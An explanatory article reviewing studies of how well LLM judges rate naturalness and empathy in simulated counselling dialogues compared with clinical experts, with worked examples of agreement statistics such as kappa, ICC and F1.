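# Why language-model judges misjudge naturalness and empathy in generated dialogue

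## What do naturalness and empathy mean in a dialogue, and how does a language model rate them?

Language models can generate conversations, with one model playing the counsellor and another the client, far faster than anyone can read them. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 simulated counselling sessions containing more than 113,000 utterances. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 of those sessions. For automated scoring, the researchers gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5-Nano the same scoring instructions as the experts.

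An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score or compare texts in place of a human rater. The written instructions, called the rubric, define each quality and explain what each point on its scale means. Rubrics for dialogue usually include some qualities that concern structure, such as whether the conversation is coherent or makes progress. Naturalness and empathy concern how the conversation comes across to a person, which makes them hard to define and check.

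### Naturalness

Naturalness is how much a conversation sounds like something real people would say to each other. It is easy to confuse with fluency. Empathetic Dialogues, an older set of questions for rating supportive replies, measures fluency by whether the replies were easy to understand and the language accurate. A reply can meet that standard and still sound unnatural. For example, if a friend writes that her dog has died, the reply "The death of a companion animal constitutes a significant loss" is clear, grammatical and on topic, but friends don't talk that way.

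Some evaluators rate a single reply in its context, while others rate the whole conversation, as Meng and colleagues did on a five-point scale from robotic to human-like. The choice matters because some kinds of unnaturalness only show up over many turns. For example, a listener sounds like a machine after praising the speaker's plan in nearly the same words six times in a row, though doing so once would sound normal.

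Naturalness has few observable properties. A rater can point to the places in a transcript where a counsellor asked an open question or where a new topic began. To rate naturalness, the rater mostly compares the text with a sense of how people talk, and has trouble saying exactly which words affected the score.

### Empathy

Unlike naturalness, which is defined too thinly, empathy has too many definitions. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, describe how some researchers treat empathy as a lasting trait of a person, others as a passing state, and others as something people do for each other in conversation. Evaluators of dialogue are mostly interested in the last of these. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, define it as acknowledging a person's emotions,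 experiences and perspectives, and responding to them sensitively, with the aim of making that person feel understood. They deliberately leave the trait aside, because asking whether a language model has it leads to confusion over what the word means.

That definition still covers both expressed empathy, which is the understanding and concern a reader can find in a reply, and felt empathy, which is how understood and cared for the recipient says they feel. The two can differ. For example, a widow who has heard "I can't imagine what you're going through" many times may not feel understood or cared for when she hears it again, even though readers would rate the sentence as kind.

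*Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, a study of medical school examinations in which actors play patients, compares three overall empathy scores: the student's own, the acted patient's and an observer's. Like the observer, an LLM judge that reads a finished transcript can rate what the words express but can at most guess what the other person felt. Some questionnaires require that guess. In Perceived Empathy, one of the four that Kumar and colleagues studied, an outside rater estimates how far a reply would make the other person feel understood, validated, accepted or cared for. When models wrote both sides of the conversation, there is no client who could report how the replies felt.

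Another standard distinction divides empathy into two parts. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone is going through and showing that you understand. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling or responding to it with warmth or concern. "So the worst part is that nobody told you" is mostly cognitive, and "I'm so sorry" is mostly affective. Language researchers have tended to study affective empathy and neglect cognitive empathy.

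Many datasets reduce all of this to a single number. Lahnala and colleagues cite Condolence, a collection of Reddit exchanges. Its makers started from a theory that describes six dimensions of how one person perceives another's situation, but asked annotators to weigh all six at once and give one rating. To find out whether such choices matter, Lahnala's team took 18 rating tasks from empathy research, trained a model on one, and then adapted it to another. The first round of training often didn't help with the second, even though it should have if the tasks measured much the same thing. How finely a task's makers had defined empathy, and how closely their labels followed the definition, predicted the benefit better than the size of the dataset or the similarity of the texts. The models were small and trained for the experiment, so the result is about datasets, not LLM judges. It does mean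 that two studies reporting "empathy scores" may have measured rather different things.

### EPITOME, a questionnaire for expressed empathy

The best-known attempt to split expressed empathy into parts is EPITOME, introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). Sharma, Miner and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to adapt scales from face-to-face therapy to short written exchanges on support forums. A rater reads one post and one reply, then scores the reply on three mechanisms, giving each 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. The examples below all answer the same post, from someone about to have an anxiety attack.

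| Mechanism | What the rater looks for | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern on the part of the person replying | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Signs that the person replying has understood the feeling or experience | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | An attempt to find out more about what the writer is going through | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

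Emotional reactions are the affective part of empathy, and the other two parts are cognitive. A reply scores 2 instead of 1 mostly by being more specific and naming a feeling. A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", scores 0 on all three.

Eight crowdworkers, trained through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 sample posts, labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies in this way. Strong emotional reactions were rare among real people, with 609 in the whole set. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that they measured only expressed empathy. They noted that the people seeking help might have felt something different, but that asking them would have been difficult and ethically risky, and that psychotherapy research links expressed empathy to good outcomes.

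EPITOME's questions draw on a coding manual for motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps clients express their own reasons for change. Meng and colleagues' simulated sessions use the same method. Its main tools are open questions, which invite more than a yes or no, and reflections, in which the counsellor restates the gist of what the client said, sometimes adding a little meaning. Coders label each utterance by type, and the manual recommends that counsellors offer at least two reflections for every question and that most of their questions be open.

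### From rubric to score

*FairJudge* (2026) treats LLM judging as an established practice with its own trained judge models and survey papers. Two papers from 2023 did much to start it. Older automatic metrics counted the words a text shared with a reference answer, which works badly for conversation, where many different replies might be fine.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for scoring one text at a time. The judge's prompt opens with a description of the task and a definition of one quality. For engagingness in dialogue, 1 means generic and dull, 2 somewhat interesting and 3 very interesting. A short list of evaluation steps follows, explaining what to read and check. Liu and colleagues had the model write these steps from the definition. The prompt ends with the conversation and a blank form, containing the name of the quality and a colon, for the model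 to fill in.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) took a simpler approach in *LLMs instead of Human Judges*. They mostly reused the instructions given to human raters, adding a line that told the model to choose one of the allowed answers without an explanation. One of those instructions was to rate from 1 to 5 how plausible it is that the last reply belongs to the dialogue, which is close to rating how natural the reply is.

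The number on the form hides some information. A language model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next piece of it, so behind a score of 4 there may have been a fair chance of a 5. Liu and colleagues noticed that on some tasks one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, crowded out the rest, and that the judge almost always answered in whole numbers even when they asked for decimals. The result was a heap of ties. Their remedy was to average the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

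score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

If a judge gives a score of 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.3, its final rating is the weighted average, 4.2. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers ran each prompt 20 times and estimated them from how often each score came up.

On Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue replies that people had already rated, GPT-4's naturalness scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the human ones, on a scale from -1 to 1. The best earlier metric had reached 0.46. GPT-4's correlations for the other three qualities, coherence, engagingness and groundedness, were between 0.53 and 0.63, so naturalness was near the bottom of the range. The self-written evaluation steps helped only slightly, raising the average correlation from 0.500 to 0.514 on a separate test with news summaries.

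### Side-by-side comparison

A judge can also compare two texts and pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The judge saw a question with two answers and chose one or declared a tie. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, judged the same material. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%. Agreement was about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality and approached 100% when one was far better.

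Comparison has its own flaws, including that the order of the answers can change the verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped them and asked again. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 24%. Researchers usually correct for this by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice. That doubles the number of judgments, which already grows quickly with the number of chatbots, since six make 15 pairs and 20 make 190. Scoring each text separately takes fewer judgments, but the scores may shift when researchers change the judge model, while preferences between two texts tend to be more stable.

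Many later studies use both methods. *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) has GPT-4 score AI therapists on empathy, logical coherence and guidance, and then compare them in pairs. The paper justifies the choice of judge partly by the high agreement in Zheng and colleagues' study, and adds two human psychotherapists as a further check. That check was a good idea, because Zheng and colleagues asked about overall helpfulness and acknowledged that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. The 85% agreement in that study on which chatbot gave the more helpful answer is weak evidence that the same model can tell how empathic a therapist was.

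### What counts as agreement

Researchers check a language-model judge by having people rate some of the same texts and comparing their ratings with the judge's. Researchers can make this comparison in several ways, which can give very different results for the same data.

If a human rater gives four conversations empathy scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an LLM judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge has ranked them correctly but scored each one a point too high.

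| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Kappa, weighted | 0.71 |
| Kappa, unweighted | -0.23 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, regardless of their average levels. A judge that rates every reply exactly one point higher than people do therefore still has a perfect correlation of 1.00 with them. The two common versions are Pearson's, which uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's, which uses their rank order.

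Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Unweighted kappa counts only exact matches, and here there are none. Raters who assigned these same scores at random would match about 19% of the time, so kappa is (0 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or -0.23, which is worse than chance. That seems harsh, since the judge was never more than one point off. Weighted kappa penalizes near misses less than large ones. The version in the table squares the distance between the two scores, so a two-point gap is penalized four times as much as a one-point gap. The average penalty here is 1 and random pairing would give 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71.

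The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the conversations. Its consistency form ignores any constant gap between the raters, while its absolute-agreement form counts that gap as error. In the example, the differences between conversations account for a variance of 1.67 and the gap between the raters for 0.5, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.67 out of 2.17, or 0.77. When the consistency figure is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement figure, the raters differ systematically and not just at random, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation*.

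Which figure matters depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a paper on how people rate photographs, explains that a rater who scores everything high is acceptable when a researcher wants only the top and bottom of a ranking, but not when the researcher wants every item above a fixed mark. If the example's rule were to keep conversations scoring 4 or higher for empathy, the human rater would keep one and the judge would keep two.

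There is no agreed threshold for a good enough kappa. A kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 is conventionally called moderate and anything from 0.6 up substantial, but Kumar and colleagues consider those bands arbitrary. They compare a judge's kappa with the kappa between human experts on the same question, which is sensible as long as the experts agree with one another.

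## What did the study that separated observable from affective qualities find?

*StoryMI* (Meng et al., July 2026) compared two LLM judges' ratings of counselling sessions with those of two people with clinical training. The judges' scores loosely followed the human scores on whether a session explored a problem or made progress, but had almost no relationship to them on whether the session sounded natural or the therapist was empathic. The researchers concluded that LLM judges can rate the observable properties of a conversation, while people are still needed to rate subtler qualities. The gap is fairly clear in the data, but the researchers' explanation fits the data less well.

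### Three agents and an invented client

Each session started from a fictional client. LLaMA 3.1-8B, a small open model, filled in a psychiatric screening questionnaire of 23 questions covering 13 kinds of symptoms, such as depression, anger and poor sleep. For each question it chose a severity from 0 to 4 and wrote a sentence or two of explanation in the client's voice. It then turned the answers into a first-person story of about 200 words, set in a single scene such as a morning routine or a dinner. The story adds what happened to the client and what it meant to them, which a score of 3 for depression does not show.

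Three agents, all running on one language model, then produce the conversation. After the client agent speaks, the interaction agent labels the client's words as change talk (in favour of changing), sustain talk (in favour of staying the same) or neutral. It also picks the therapist's next technique, which can be a reflection, a question or "input" (information, advice and the like). The therapist agent writes one or two utterances using that technique. From the tenth turn on, the system also checks for signs that the two are saying goodbye and ends the session if it finds them.

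GPT-5-Nano and five small open models each generated 1,000 sessions from the same clients and stories. The open models were Gemma-7B, Phi-4-14B, LLaMA 3.1-8B, OpenChat-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters.

To find out whether the interaction agent made a difference, the researchers compared each therapist's mix of techniques with a recommended one of 50% reflections, 25% questions, 20% input and 5% anything else. The formula is

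score = exp(−Σ p × ln(p / q))

where p is a technique's share of the session and q its recommended share. A perfect match scores 1. A therapist who used six reflections, three questions and one piece of input would score 0.91. GPT-5-Nano's sessions scored 0.81 with the full system, 0.64 when nothing chose the therapist's techniques, and 0.61 when the story was missing as well. The interaction agent evidently does steer the therapist. Whether the steering makes a session more natural or more empathic is another matter, because the comparison used only counts of techniques and statistics about word choice.

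### Six qualities, two raters and two judges

The shared rubric scores six qualities from 1 to 5. Empathy and Adherence concern the therapist alone, and the others concern the whole conversation.

| Quality | What the rater considers | What earns a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Logical structure and smooth transitions | Several abrupt or confusing jumps |
| Depth | Whether the talk reaches underlying emotions, beliefs and history | Staying with events or generic names for feelings |
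| Progress | Whether the conversation moves forward | Repeating steps or getting sidetracked |
| Naturalness | Whether it sounds human and unscripted | Sounding artificial, with little variety |
| Empathy | Whether the therapist understands and accepts the client's perspective | Staying on the surface or misreading the feeling |
| Adherence | Whether the therapist carries out the chosen MI technique | Using the technique barely or unclearly |

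The two human raters scored 20 sessions from each model. Their weighted kappa was 0.51 overall and 0.79 for Adherence, the highest of the six qualities. Adherence may be easier to agree on because raters can compare what the therapist said with a named technique. The paper gives no separate kappa for Naturalness or Empathy, which is unfortunate because a judge can hardly match human scores on a quality the raters disagree about.

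GPT-5-Nano was the main judge. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-5 nano*, describes it as the fastest and cheapest version of GPT-5, and *GPT-5 nano* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, ranks it 130th of 242 models. Because GPT-5-Nano had also written a sixth of the sessions and might have favoured its own work, the researchers added a second judge, GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. GLM-5 is far larger, with 744 billion parameters according to the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026).

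GPT-5-Nano scored its own sessions lower than GLM-5 did on every quality except Depth. It ranked itself first among the six models, but GLM-5 ranked it second, so there is little sign of favouritism. Both judges rated the sessions as more natural than the human raters did. GPT-5-Nano gave them an average of 4.39 for Naturalness and GLM-5 gave them 4.81, while the human raters gave them 3.20.

The LLM judges sometimes scored sessions lower than people did. Both ranked LLaMA's sessions highest on Depth, but people gave them 4.96 and the LLM score was 3.84. Subtracting a fixed amount from every LLM score would therefore not make the scores match people's.

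### How closely the judges followed the human raters

The researchers measured agreement with Pearson's correlation and two rank-based ones. These are the Pearson figures.

| Quality | GPT-5-Nano and people | GLM-5 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

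Elsewhere in the paper, a figure and the surrounding text list Progress at 0.36 and Depth at 0.33, and the discrepancy is not explained. In both versions, the same two qualities are well ahead of the rest.

Meng and colleagues overstate their results when they write that judges "reliably" assess topical exploration and logical progression. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that goes along with the other. That share is about 14% for Depth with GPT-5-Nano and 29% for Progress with GLM-5, the best result in the study. A developer who used these judges to pick the deepest sessions would do better than chance but would still miss many that the experts rated highly.

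GLM-5 did somewhat better on Naturalness, and one of the rank correlations, 0.22, was statistically significant. The Pearson correlation, 0.17, was not, and a value that size can occur by chance with only 120 sessions. A larger model may therefore detect some of what people object to in artificial dialogue, but the evidence is weak. GLM-5 did no better on Empathy. It was slightly ahead on Pearson's correlation and slightly behind on both rank correlations, and all the figures were below 0.1.

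### Two sessions, scored by people and by a judge

The paper includes two of GPT-5-Nano's sessions as examples of good and bad counselling. In session 769, the client is restless and numb, has intrusive thoughts about addiction, and feels brushed off when trying to talk about it. The therapist reflects this back and asks for one small moment that day when the client felt even a little in control. Over the next dozen turns, they work out a habit of pausing for a single breath, discuss what might get in the way, and make a plan. At the end, the therapist asks what the client will do first if things get worse before the next session.

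The client in session 111 woke to an alarm with racing thoughts, felt detached, and is worried about work. Within four turns, the plan is to sit with both feet flat, breathe to a count and say "I'm here". The client then repeats the plan and the therapist praises it, three times in a row, as "a solid plan", then "a clear, doable step", then "a solid, doable first step". Each of these replies begins with "That sounds like". This continues for another eight turns before the therapist abruptly says goodbye.

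| Quality | People, 769 | People, 111 | Judge, 769 | Judge, 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Depth | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Progress | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Naturalness | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Empathy | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Adherence | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 29 | 11 | 26 | 29 |

The judge scored the bad session, 111, three points higher in total than the good one, 769. Its total for session 111 equaled the total that people gave session 769.

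The rubric should have prevented this. It lists little variety as a sign of a 2 for Naturalness and repeated steps as a sign of a 2 for Progress, and the judge was given that text. The therapist's instructions also forbade repetitive sentence patterns and the phrase "It sounds like", yet the therapist used a near copy of that phrase. Each reply is polite and on topic when read alone, and the repetition only shows when a reader compares the replies.

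Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2014), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, tell coders of real counselling sessions that a therapist's affirmations may be credible the first two or three times but typically stop counting after that. General approval or cheerleading does not count at all. The manual also separates empathy from warmth and support. To earn a 5 for empathy, a therapist has to show an understanding of what the client means but hasn't said, which "a solid, doable first step" does not do. StoryMI's rubric is a little looser, since it covers acceptance as well as understanding, but its human raters still gave the session a 2.

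Simple counting would not have caught the problem either. StoryMI's own labels record the three replies as reflections, which the method encourages, so repeating them improves the ratio of reflections to questions. The system also estimates how many reflections are complex, meaning that they add something to what the client said, by measuring how similar the two texts are and how many new words the reply contains. Any reply that doesn't fit the definitions of the simpler types counts as complex, even if it has little to do with the client's words. Moyers and colleagues instead tell human coders to treat doubtful cases as simple. GPT-5-Nano's therapists scored 98% on the system's measure of complex reflections.

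The two sessions were hand-picked, so they show that a judge can go wrong this badly but not how often. In session 111, the judge erred on more than naturalness and empathy, scoring both Coherence and Progress three points too high.

### Are the qualities that judges can rate the observable ones?

Meng and colleagues explain the correlations by what a rater has to judge for each quality. In their view, Depth and Progress concern things a reader can observe, such as whether the conversation gets past surface remarks and moves on without repeating itself. The other four require a subtler sense of flow, authenticity, emotional attunement and skill. They therefore propose a hybrid protocol in which LLM judges do the initial filtering and experts rate the qualities that LLM judges handle badly, especially empathy and naturalness. This is appealing because it would reduce the work for two experts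 faced with 6,000 sessions.

Coherence does not fit this explanation well. The rubric defines it as logical structure with smooth transitions, and a rater can point to an abrupt jump in a transcript as easily as to a repeated step. Progress is defined very similarly, as whether the conversation moves forward logically. Yet GPT-5-Nano's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.43 for Progress and 0.10 for Coherence, and GLM-5's at 0.54 and 0.13.

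The judges' poor results on adherence are even harder to explain. Human raters agreed on adherence more than on any other quality, so the text must contain something that two people can find independently. The judges mostly missed it, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.17. Subtlety doesn't seem to explain this, because people should also have trouble agreeing on a subtle quality.

Depth has the opposite problem. It covers core beliefs, life history and underlying emotions, which seem at least as subtle as whether a therapist has understood someone. The Empathy rubric even includes exploration, since a therapist who acknowledges a feeling without exploring it gets a 3. The study didn't sort the six qualities into observable and subtle beforehand. The rubric's only division is between the therapist and the whole conversation, and that doesn't fit the results either.

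Part of the pattern may simply reflect how little the judges' scores varied. Both judges gave GPT-5-Nano's sessions an average of at least 4.9 for Empathy, and scores that are almost all 5s can't correlate strongly with anyone else's.

Both judges' results separate Progress and Depth from the other four qualities, even though the judges come from different companies and differ greatly in size. The word "observable" is a poor guide to which group a new quality will belong to. Someone who relied on it might have a judge score Coherence and Adherence because their definitions look concrete, and would get scores almost unrelated to the experts'.

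### Open questions and empathy

The study also found that human raters gave the highest Empathy scores to the two models whose therapists asked the largest share of open questions. LLaMA scored 4.97 with 92% open questions, and Phi-4 scored 4.95 with 95%. The other four models had lower scores, and 7% to 29% of their questions were open. Meng and colleagues see this as support for the principle in motivational interviewing that open questions show an accepting interest in the client. They add that human raters seem to recognize this more readily than judges do.

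The idea is reasonable, but six models are too few to show much. If open questions had nothing to do with empathy, the two models that asked the most of them would still rank as the two most empathetic one time in 15. With ten automatic measures and six human ratings, there were also 60 pairs in which a pattern might appear.

LLaMA and Phi-4 also produced the longest utterances of the six models, averaging 55 and 133 words respectively, while the others averaged between 27 and 42. Raters may have seen more understanding in longer replies. Both models also asked more questions than they offered reflections, the reverse of what the method recommends. LLaMA's therapists asked about ten questions for every reflection, and Phi-4's about two. So either the raters' idea of empathy differed from the manuals', or something else about these sessions appealed to them.

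The manuals now put less emphasis on open questions. StoryMI's target of more than 70% open questions comes from a manual published in 2000. Moyers and colleagues no longer have coders separate open questions from closed ones, and instead ask them to consider how a therapist's questions affect the conversation as a whole. They also note that their thresholds for good practice come from expert opinion and lack data to validate them.

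The scores allow few finer comparisons, because with two raters and 20 sessions per model, an average of 4.97 means that nearly every rating was a 5. A better test would compare sessions by the same model that have replies of similar length but different numbers of open questions. If sessions with more open questions still got higher empathy ratings, that would be evidence against Meng and colleagues' distinction between observable and affective qualities, because part of what people rate as empathy would be something a judge could count.

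## Do other studies find that judges misrate empathy?

In Meng and colleagues' counselling sessions, the LLM judges' empathy scores were almost unrelated to the scores people gave. Some studies with different conversations, questions and raters found a similar failure, while others found that a judge agreed with trained experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers gave the judges different tasks. It is much easier to tell which of nine chatbots is warmest on average than to tell which of two decent replies shows more understanding.

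### Inflated scores and a sensible ranking

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, tested LLM judges on 10,000 replies to people describing mental-health problems. Each of 1,000 messages from counselling datasets had its original reply and one from each of nine language models. Three experts with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, without knowing their source. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025, scored them using the same rubric.

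The replies could be hard to tell apart. In the paper's sample conversation, a 19-year-old describes mood swings, speeding while upset and throwing things. Seven of the nine models open by welcoming the message or praising the courage it took to write it. Under the rubric, a reply scores 5 for Empathy if it is deeply empathic and fully validates the person's feelings, and 4 if it is warm but could be deeper.

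Every judge gave higher Empathy scores than the experts did. GPT-4o's average was 4.78 and the experts' was 3.96, a gap of 0.82 points. o4-mini had the smallest gap, 0.58 points. Three of the four judges overrated Empathy more than any other quality. The fourth, Gemini, overrated only Helpfulness more.

The table gives averages across the four judges, using both forms of the intraclass correlation.

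| Quality | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judges' score minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.89 | 0.85 | +0.08 |
| Guidance | 0.88 | 0.70 | +0.49 |
| Empathy | 0.87 | 0.41 | +0.69 |
| Helpfulness | 0.83 | 0.56 | +0.58 |
| Understanding | 0.71 | 0.52 | +0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.32 | +0.32 |
| Safety | 0.45 | 0.30 | +0.20 |

The judges ranked the sources of the replies on Empathy in nearly the same order as the experts did, with consistency between 0.84 and 0.91. Their absolute agreement with the experts was only 0.29 to 0.50, because their scores were too high.

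Badawi and colleagues call Guidance, Informativeness, Relevance and Safety cognitive qualities and the other three affective. The judges' rankings were worst on Relevance and Safety, both cognitive, although Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges are reliable on cognitive qualities such as guidance and less so on empathy. The poor rankings on Safety may be partly because the experts gave every model an average between 4.46 and 4.96, so the models differed little. Even so, the cognitive and affective labels predict the judges' performance about as poorly as Meng and colleagues' distinction between observable and subtle qualities did.

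The high consistency figures also need careful interpretation because the researchers calculated them from average scores. Each judge's ranking is based on nine averages of 1,000 replies each. A judge that often misjudges single replies can still rank the averages correctly because many of its errors cancel out. With only nine averages, the figures are also imprecise. When the researchers recalculated GPT-4o's consistency on Empathy from random resamples of the nine, most results fell between 0.33 and 0.89.

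The paper also reports that, across individual replies, the average squared gap between Claude's Empathy scores and the experts' was 1.18. Constant inflation of 0.64 points accounts for only 0.41 of that (0.64 squared). Subtracting 0.64 from all of Claude's scores would leave 0.77, so it would still typically miss by almost 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The results for the other three judges are similar.

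Calibration, which Badawi and colleagues suggest for judges that are consistently too generous, would therefore correct the average score but leave large errors on single replies. These judges could help a developer choose the most empathic of several chatbots, but there is much less reason to trust them to catch individual cold replies.

### Noticing when empathy is missing

In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) tested judges on a task close to spotting cold replies. They had language models play both a chatbot and its user, giving the user a scene, a personality and a mood. This produced almost 36,000 usable dialogues in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, and they chose 100 in each language.

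Annotators trained in linguistics then marked whether the chatbot had shown any of eight faults. One was a lack of empathy, meaning it failed to show appropriate emotional understanding when the context called for it. The judges answered the same yes-or-no questions. In the study's January 2026 revision, they included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, as well as models from Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

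Any given fault is absent from most dialogues, so a judge that never reported it would usually be right. The researchers therefore used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the judge reports.

Suppose 12 of 100 dialogues lack empathy, and a judge flags 10 dialogues, of which 4 really do. Its precision is 4 out of 10 and its recall is 4 out of 12, so

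F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.33 / (0.40 + 0.33) = 0.36

This judge still classifies 86 of the 100 dialogues correctly, and its F1 for recognizing dialogues without the fault is 0.92.

The real results look much like the example. Judges were about as good as people at recognizing dialogues without faults. But even the best judges had F1 scores below 0.4 for detecting a lack of empathy and for detecting a lack of common sense. When the researchers scored the human annotators against each other, people did better than the best judge at detecting every fault except unintelligible text.

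The judges came close to people on repetition, although the annotators agreed with each other less often on it than on most faults. The judges' result is a little surprising because GPT-5-Nano had given top marks for progress and naturalness to a counselling session in which the therapist kept praising the same plan. Judges may detect repetition when asked about it directly but overlook it when scoring a more general quality.

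Mendonça and colleagues suggest that empathy is hard for judges to rate because its absence leaves few explicit signs in the text and because empathy is inherently subjective. Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, because it would also affect the annotators, who agreed with each other more than any judge agreed with them.

The choice of dialogues could have biased the result in either direction. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, first labelled the whole collection, and the researchers then selected a balanced mix of the faults it had reported. Cold replies that GPT-4.1 missed are therefore underrepresented, which probably makes the test easier. But the selection also includes GPT-4.1's false alarms, and judges that tend to make similar errors would repeat them, which would lower their precision.

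The simulated users were also very cooperative. Mendonça and colleagues note that a language model playing the user seldom points out a chatbot's failings. A real person who felt brushed off might write "you're not listening to me", which would give the judge a strong hint.

### Agreement close to that of experts

Kumar and colleagues found much better agreement. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their study in February 2026, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026). They collected 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one side describes a personal problem and a person offers support. Each dataset had its own questionnaire, with 21 questions in total across the four.

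Crowdworkers, three experts and three LLMs (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answered the questions. The LLMs' answers were similar, so the researchers used only Gemini's for the main comparisons. For each question, they used weighted kappa to measure agreement between Gemini's answers and the median of the experts' answers. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for pairs of experts and 0.33 for crowdworkers and experts.

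The comparison slightly favors Gemini because it was compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any single expert's ratings and so easier to match. Comparing each expert with the median of the other two would have been fairer, and the experts might then have agreed somewhat better than Gemini did. This doesn't explain the large gap between Gemini and the crowdworkers, since both were compared with the same median.

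The averages also hide a wide spread between questions. In the table, the experts' figure is the middle one of the three pairs.

| Question | What the rater looks for in the support | Experts with each other | Gemini with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging Elaboration | Questions that invite the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Explorations | An attempt to explore the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 |
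| Practical Advice | Advice, suggestions or offers of help | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Validating Emotions | Validation of the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Interpretations | An understanding of the person's experiences and feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Empathy | An understanding of the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing Emotions | Dismissal of the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed most when a question was about something identifiable in the text, such as whether the supporter asked questions or gave advice. They agreed less when they had to judge what the supporter meant or how well the supporter had understood. Gemini tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between the experts' agreement with each other and their agreement with Gemini was 0.67.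 For crowdworkers, the corresponding figure was 0.17.

The last two rows resemble the failures in the other studies. The Empathy question is close to what Meng and colleagues asked their judges, and Gemini fell well short of the experts on it. For Dismissing Emotions, the rater has to spot a fault, as in the study by Mendonça and colleagues, and Gemini's 0.17 was its lowest figure on any question. The experts considered the remark "Yea, we all wish things were different" dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. The remark sounds friendly, and crowdworkers disagreed about it, with one marking it as validating the person's emotions. Each figure comes from only 50 conversations, so a single row is rough evidence, but both rows agree with larger studies.

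Kumar and colleagues also found little of the leniency that Badawi and colleagues saw in language-model judges. In Kumar's study, the crowdworkers were the lenient raters, giving higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

Part of the result conflicts with earlier evidence. Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 LLMs on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human ratings, and found that all the LLMs matched non-experts better than experts on graded scales. But the experts and non-experts had rated different datasets. Kumar and colleagues had experts and non-experts rate the same conversations, so their comparison is cleaner, at least for empathy.

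### Telling chatbots apart and telling replies apart

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found fairly good agreement on empathy, this time for support written by models. The study simulated users who become more difficult during a conversation. A user might first hesitantly describe a morally doubtful situation, then blame others, then challenge the chatbot, and finally refuse to change position. Five chatbots responded to these users, and GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10 on four qualities.

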